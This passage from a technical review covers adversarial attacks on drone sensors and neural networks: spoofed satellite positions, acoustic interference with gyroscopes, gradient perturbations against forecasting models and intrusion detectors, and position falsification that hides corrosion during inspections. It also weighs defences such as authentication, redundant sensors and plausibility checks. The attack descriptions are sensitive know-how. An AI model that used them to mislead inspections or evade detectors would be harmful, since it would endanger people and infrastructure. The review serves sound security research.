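Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat all five as attacks that confuse the network, but the magnet unbalanced the wheel, so the network's diagnosis in that case was arguably correct. The worn shaft is a better example of a hidden fault, although the network had no category for it. The moved sensor is the clearest false alarm, because the machine was unchanged but the network reported a fault in about half of cases. A hard landing could shift a drone's vibration sensor by a similar amount without any attacker.

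The attacks on regression models apply more directly to the network of Sarker and colleagues, which estimates how much of each propeller has broken off. An attacker could use a CW attack with a directional penalty to lower the estimate for one rotor. If the drone is set to land once a propeller has lost 10% of its blades, and the true loss is 12%, the attack only has to lower the estimate by slightly more than 2 percentage points to prevent the landing. No published experiment appears to have tested this in flight.

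### A correct reading in the wrong place

An attacker can also hide damage by falsifying the drone's estimated position, without altering the damage measurement or its prediction. Suppose a steel wall is 3.0 mm thick except for a small corroded patch, where it is 2.2 mm thick, and false data shift the drone's estimated position 20 cm to the right. When the estimated position is at the patch, the drone is 20 cm to the left of it. The probe correctly measures 3.0 mm there, and the software records the patch as sound.

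If the drone goes on to cover the whole wall, it will measure 2.2 mm at the patch but record that reading 20 cm to the right. A repair crew would then cut into healthy steel and leave the corroded part in place. One position error would cause both a missed defect and a false alarm, even though every thickness reading was correct.

Errors of this size can occur without an attack. In *Long Duration Inspection of GNSS-Denied Environments with a Tethered UAV-UGV Marsupial System* (2025), a drone without satellite positioning located 12 markers that stood for defects. The average error per marker ranged from 3.1 to 19.8 cm, with an overall mean of 10.7 cm. A false shift of 10 or 20 cm might therefore pass as ordinary error.

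The drone's own records may not reveal an error in its position estimate. Veenstra and colleagues report that the probe was about 6 cm from its target during contact, but they measured this against the drone's position estimate. If an attack had moved that estimate by a metre, the log could still have shown an error of 6 cm.

Photographs are vulnerable in the same way, because an image can show a crack clearly but carry the wrong location. *TEE-Protected Drone Inspection for Critical Infrastructure* (Wang, 2026) lists false location tags, false timestamps and the omission of pictures of damage among the ways to mislead an inspection. If software matches photographs to the flight path by time, a one-second timestamp error on a drone flying at 2 metres per second shifts each picture's assigned location by 2 metres. Wang also considers dishonest pilots, who have legitimate access to the drone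 and its files.

Wang proposes that a protected part of the drone's processor encrypt and digitally sign the data. The signature would expose any later change, but a false position that enters before signing would receive a valid signature. To catch such false positions, Wang adds an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal flight data and raises an alarm when its error in rebuilding new data exceeds a threshold. This is another residual test, so an attacker could try to keep the error below the threshold. A steady 20 cm offset would probably change the flight data too little to trigger an alarm. Wang analyses these attacks without running an experiment.

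### Checks that would catch each error

| Error | Repeat pass | Second sensor | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, wrong place | Helps if the position comes from a different source | Camera or laser match to a fixed landmark | Helps if a photograph shows the surroundings |
| Hidden structural damage | Helps if the attack has stopped | A measurement that uses different physics | Helps only if someone examines results without alarms |
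| False report of structural damage | Helps if the attack has stopped | The same | Usually catches it, at the cost of a visit |
| Hidden fault in the drone | A test run on the ground | Motor current or rotor speed | A look at the propellers before take-off |
| False report of a fault in the drone | A test run after landing | The same | A look at the propellers after landing |

Averaging repeat passes reduces random error but not a steady bias. In the vibration example, a damaged motor with an average residual of 1.2 would trigger an alarm on 69% of single readings, or 40% if an attack raised every prediction by 0.3. Averaging nine readings would raise the alarm rate to 93% without the attack but lower it to 23% with the attack, because the average residual would settle at 0.9, just below the threshold. To benefit from the reduced noise, the operator would have to lower the threshold. At 0.5,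 the averaged readings would reveal the damage almost every time, even during the attack.

A repeat pass should use different evidence to check the drone's position. *Cross-Session 3D LiDAR and Camera Fusion for Robust Localization* compares what the drone's sensors detect with a map from earlier inspections. This could expose a false shift in position, as long as the attacker hasn't also altered the map or the new scans. The comparison is harder on flat surfaces, such as those of bridges, because one part looks much like another. Painted or bolted markers next to known defects would give the camera distinct features to find.

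As with the roll-angle monitor, a second sensor should be one that the same attack can't reach. For instance, an ultrasonic reading could confirm corrosion that appears in a suspicious photograph. But when two sensors disagree, someone has to decide which is right. *Monitoring data of the openLAB research bridge* (2025) reports that faulty sensors remain difficult to distinguish from real damage, partly because researchers can't deliberately damage a bridge that is in use. They can damage the openLAB bridge, which is a research structure, and its data cover several types of sensor and several kinds of damage. Researchers could use such data to test whether an attack on one sensor leaves a detectable conflict with the others.

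What human reviewers can detect depends on what they are shown. Yang and colleagues say that professionals could recognise the state of the model bridge from its raw accelerations, whereas the Los Alamos recordings looked alike until software converted them to frequency response functions. Lee and colleagues found no visible difference between clean and attacked waveforms.

Reviewers also tend to look at alarms, and hidden damage doesn't trigger one. An operator can have them examine a random sample of the results that passed. If they check 5% of these, they have a 5% chance of finding a single hidden defect and a 64% chance of finding at least one of twenty. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against an attack on a whole survey, but not against an attacker who wants to hide one particular crack.

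## Tests on real drones: can an attacker alter the signals?

Most of the attacks on sensor data so far changed numbers in a stored file or a simulation. On a flying drone, the attacker has to change what a sensor or radio link delivers, at the right moment and by the right amount, and the change has to survive the drone's filtering. Researchers have tampered with sensors in flight and have fooled drones' neural networks with computed perturbations. No published study appears to have done both against a network that forecasts the drone's own state.

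### What editing a file leaves out

Interfering with a real signal often changes several quantities together, so the attacker can't set each one independently. For example, false satellite positions affect the drone's estimated position and velocity but not its gyroscope readings.

Timing matters because the effect of a change depends on its place in the window. In the altitude example, FGSM raised the older reading by 0.1 m and lowered the newer one by 0.1 m, which lowered the forecast by 0.3 m. If the same changes arrive one reading late, the older reading is unaltered and the newer one is 0.1 m too high. The forecast then rises by 0.2 m to 10.6 m. The true altitude is 10.5 m, so the error is 0.1 m, the same size as with no attack.

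Imprecision affects this attack less than it affects a CW attack. If each change misses its intended size by a random 5 cm or so, the forecast still falls by 0.2 to 0.4 m in most cases. A CW attack looks for the smallest change that works, which leaves no margin, so the same errors would make it fall short of its target about half the time. To compensate, an attacker would have to aim for a larger shift than the one they need.

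Filtering is probably the biggest obstacle, because it smooths out the sharp jumps that FGSM relies on, though it lets slow changes through. Suppose a simple filter moves its altitude estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reading, and the predictor uses these estimates. If FGSM changes two successive raw readings by +0.1 m and −0.1 m, the estimates change by +1 cm and −0.1 cm, and the forecast falls by only 1.2 cm. An attacker who knows the filter can do better with a steady bias of 0.1 m, which passes through almost in full after a few seconds.

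Slow or carefully shaped changes can still do a lot of damage. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, simulated a drone whose neural network chose its velocity from a Kalman filter's estimates. A search over many simulated flights found the false satellite positions that did the most harm while the filter's consistency test flagged only about 5% of readings, close to its normal rate. Missions succeeded about 98% of the time without an attack and 28–29% of the time with this one. Under a simpler attack that added an error to the positions, about 45% succeeded. An attack can therefore remain harmful after passing through a Kalman filter. However, the network steers the drone rather than forecasting its state, the search did not use gradients, and Panda leaves tests on physical drones to future work.

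### Routes to the signal

A satellite receiver works out its position from weak radio signals, so a transmitter on the ground can interfere with them. *Safety in Embodied AI* distinguishes attacks that create counterfeit signals from attacks that record real ones and retransmit them after a delay. Jamming only blocks the signals, so an attacker can use it to remove a measurement but not to choose its value. Satellite readings arrive only about 5 to 10 times a second, so an attacker has few of them to alter.

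*Injected and Delivered* (2018) tested 25 devices and found that sound affected the inertial sensors in 23 of them. The degree of control varied from device to device. An attacker needs such control to apply a computed perturbation, but needs much less to disrupt a sensor. *ConfuSense* (2025) describes an attack that changes how a drone's sensors are configured, which can stall the Kalman filter. In its experiments, this crashed drones or sent them more than 30 m off course. These failures are serious, but causing them is very different from adding a few chosen centimetres to each reading.

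Attacking a data link comes closest to editing a file, because someone who controls the link can set each value exactly. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) warns that missing authentication lets an attacker inject commands or falsify the data that a drone reports. It says that over a million vehicles run ArduPilot. The falsified reports would not reach a predictor on board the drone.

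### Intrusion detectors: real flights, edited recordings

An intrusion detector labels a drone's data as normal or as signs of an attack. *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations* (Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues, June 2025) used both real tampering and the FGSM, BIM and CW attacks, but at separate stages.

Researchers flew a small commercial drone over a mat ten feet wide and altered the data passing between the drone and its controller. This false data injection pushed the drone 10 units off course while the controller's records looked normal. Their paper equates 10 units with one foot. However, the drone could move 150 units in each direction from the centre, so if that range spans the mat, 10 units are only about a third of a foot (10 cm).

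The detectors were trained and tested on the recordings of normal and attacked flights. These recordings contain 31 physical quantities, such as position and attitude, and 34 "cyber" quantities that describe the radio traffic, such as packet length and signal strength. Richeson and colleagues then applied FGSM, BIM and CW to the recorded samples, not to a drone in flight. The table shows the accuracy of detectors that used both kinds of data. The support vector machine (SVM) separates normal from attacked flight data with a simple boundary, and the feed-forward network does not use earlier readings.

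| Detector | False data injection only | With FGSM | With BIM | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 86.0% | 65.2% | 64.9% | not tested |
| Feed-forward network | 91.4% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 86.0% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 98.9% | 87.0% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Ensemble | 94.5% | 93.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

The attacks lowered the accuracy of the four ordinary detectors by about 20 percentage points on average, while the ensemble lost only about 3. The ensemble is an autoencoder that feeds the output of a Transformer into an LSTM and is trained only on normal flights. Most of the benefit seems to come from this design rather than from combining physical and cyber data, because the ensemble lost only 3.6 points with physical data alone and 4.0 with cyber data alone.

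The ensemble also made more mistakes than the Transformer when there was no adversarial perturbation (5.5% against 1.1%), so an operator who expects few attacks might prefer the Transformer. It is unclear whether the researchers computed new perturbations against the ensemble, which would be the harder test.

In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who cannot access the detector's parameters. They trained five detectors on the earlier recordings. For the transfer attacks, they computed perturbations on models trained with a public dataset from a similar testbed. Two other attacks used only the detector's outputs. The boundary attack uses a search similar to the one *DTP-Attack* uses against path predictors, while ZOO estimates the gradient by changing each input slightly and observing the output. The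 researchers again put the altered samples into a recorded test set. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | False data injection | FGSM and BIM, transferred | CW, transferred | Boundary attack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| SVM | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Feed-forward network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
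| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

The abstract reports falls of up to 85 percentage points for shallow models and up to 64 for deep ones, though it writes both as percentages. The 85-point fall was in a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had only five trees, each at most two decisions deep, so its result is weak evidence about shallow models in general. The 64-point fall is the LSTM's average over the boundary attack and ZOO, and ZOO alone took the LSTM from 99.6% to 32.0%.

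The false-alarm rates suggest that something besides the perturbations changed between tests. A detector's false-alarm rate depends on how it labels normal samples. Evasion attacks don't alter those samples, so the rate should be the same in every column, but the convolutional network's ranged from 0.2% to 39.5%. Using different normal samples or retraining the detectors between tests could explain this, and either could also have affected the detection rates.

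Both studies also leave unclear what the altered samples represent. Their formulas start from a "benign" sample. If that means data from a normal flight, a detector that labelled the altered version normal missed only the perturbation, not a diverted drone. But "benign" may just mean "unperturbed". The inputs also include hardware addresses and status flags. FGSM with the papers' budget of 0.5 treats these as ordinary numbers that can change by a fraction, but a flag in a real radio packet can't have a fractional value.

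Asif, Rahman and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, used public flight logs to test attacks on a detector of false satellite signals. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 93.8% to 73.5%, and PGD with ε = 0.35 lowered it to 77.1%. PGD did less damage despite a perturbation limit 3.5 times as large, so it was probably badly configured. Training with synthetic data and adversarial samples raised the average detection rate under FGSM from 26% to 94%. The detector's inputs include the receiver's noise level and estimates of its own accuracy. An attacker broadcasting false signals would affect all of these at once and could not set each to the value that FGSM requires.

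The results for these detectors show that gradient attacks work on data from real drones when the attacker can edit the data freely. Because all of the detectors output labels, the results don't show how far an attack could shift a forecast of altitude or roll.

### What flight tests have shown

Han and Kim (2026), in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, steered simulated drones to within 10 m of a chosen target in 85.1% of 1,200 attempts. They also succeeded in all seven real flights, which started about 52 m from the target. They assume that the attacker can already inject a bias into a sensor and observe the drone from outside. The real flights tested neither ability, because software added the bias and the attack used the drone's own sensor data. Han and Kim describe the result as an upper bound, not a complete physical demonstration. Their attack targets the autopilot's estimation and control,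 not a neural predictor.

Physical interference has also fooled a neural network in flight, although that network processed images. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used sound to disturb the stabilised camera mount of a drone that was following a person or vehicle. They planned the disturbance using a substitute for the drone's tracking software, aiming to make the tracker switch to the wrong target. The tracker either switched targets or lost its target in 95.5% of real-world tests on a commercial drone, some on a bench and some in flight. In simulation, it switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in 18.6%, for an overall success rate of 93.6%. The most reliable version of the attack requires a device attached to the drone, so the attacker needs physical access before the flight.

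*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* comes closer than any other study to a gradient attack on a regression model in flight. Its target network estimates a person's position and heading from a camera image, and the drone uses the estimate to follow that person. The researchers used the network's gradients to design printed patterns that make it output a position the attacker chooses. In real flights, a second drone carried the patterns in front of the first and drew it away from the person. *FlyTrap* (2025) used a patterned umbrella to make tracking drones, including commercial ones, come dangerously close.

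Cameras may be easier to attack than inertial or satellite sensors. A printed pattern can contain thousands of values chosen by the attacker and reaches the network without passing through a Kalman filter. The pattern also stays in view, so the attacker doesn't have to time each reading. Success with printed patterns is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on a short window of filtered flight data.

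The roll-angle attack targeted a neural forecast of the drone's own state, but only in simulation. To test such an attack in flight, researchers would have to alter a sensor's output before it reaches the Kalman filter, within limits that physical interference could achieve, and measure how the network's forecast changes. Software could add the false signal safely, as in Han and Kim's flights, but that would not show whether an outsider could produce the signal.

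### Authentication, redundant sensors and plausibility checks

Authentication attaches a cryptographic code to each message, and the receiver checks the code with a key. Someone without the key can't alter the message unnoticed. Authenticating messages in both directions should have stopped the false data injection on Richeson and colleagues' testbed, since the attack relied on changing messages between the drone and its controller.

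Authentication protects against counterfeit satellite signals but not necessarily against recorded ones, because a retransmitted signal still carries a valid code. The receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, so one microsecond of delay adds about 300 m. The receiver would need another way to detect the delay, such as a good clock or a comparison with inertial data. Authentication also does not help when sound disturbs a gyroscope inside the drone.

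Redundant sensors can help there if the same interference doesn't affect them all. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) presents a method that doesn't assume that any particular sensor is reliable. It compares past measurements to work out every state the drone could plausibly be in, then changes any command that would be unsafe in one of those states. For example, if the readings allow the drone to be either 2 m or 5 m from a wall, it must behave as if the distance were 2 m. In a test on a real drone under a sensor attack, the method kept the flight safe. However, this caution may prevent the drone from getting close enough to inspect anything when its position is uncertain.

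Plausibility checks compare sensor readings with each other and with the laws of motion. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) explains why such checks make an attack harder. If an attacker falsifies only the camera images, the drone moves off course and its other sensors record the movement. To stay hidden, the attacker has to falsify the images and the other readings together, and the false course has to diverge from the true one smoothly, as a real drone's would. In simulations, attacks that met these conditions misled a drone that was following or landing on a vehicle, and neither a statistical nor a neural detector caught them. The attacker needed a good model of the drone's motion and access to its current images and sensor readings.

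A detector can also miss an attack that stays within normal limits. In Han and Kim's simulations, a detector based on the physics of flight flagged only 5 of the 21 successful attacks. In Panda's simulations, four detectors that examined the filter's residuals did little better than guessing. Detectors that examined the estimated flight path raised an alarm in 10–20% of attacked flights.

Panda did find a sign of the attack at a later stage of processing. During training, the navigation network had learned to predict how well a flight would go, and attacked flights went worse than predicted on average. The difference was hard to see at a single moment but clearer over a whole flight, by which time it may be too late to prevent a collision. The calculation also used the true distance to obstacles, which a drone under attack may not know.
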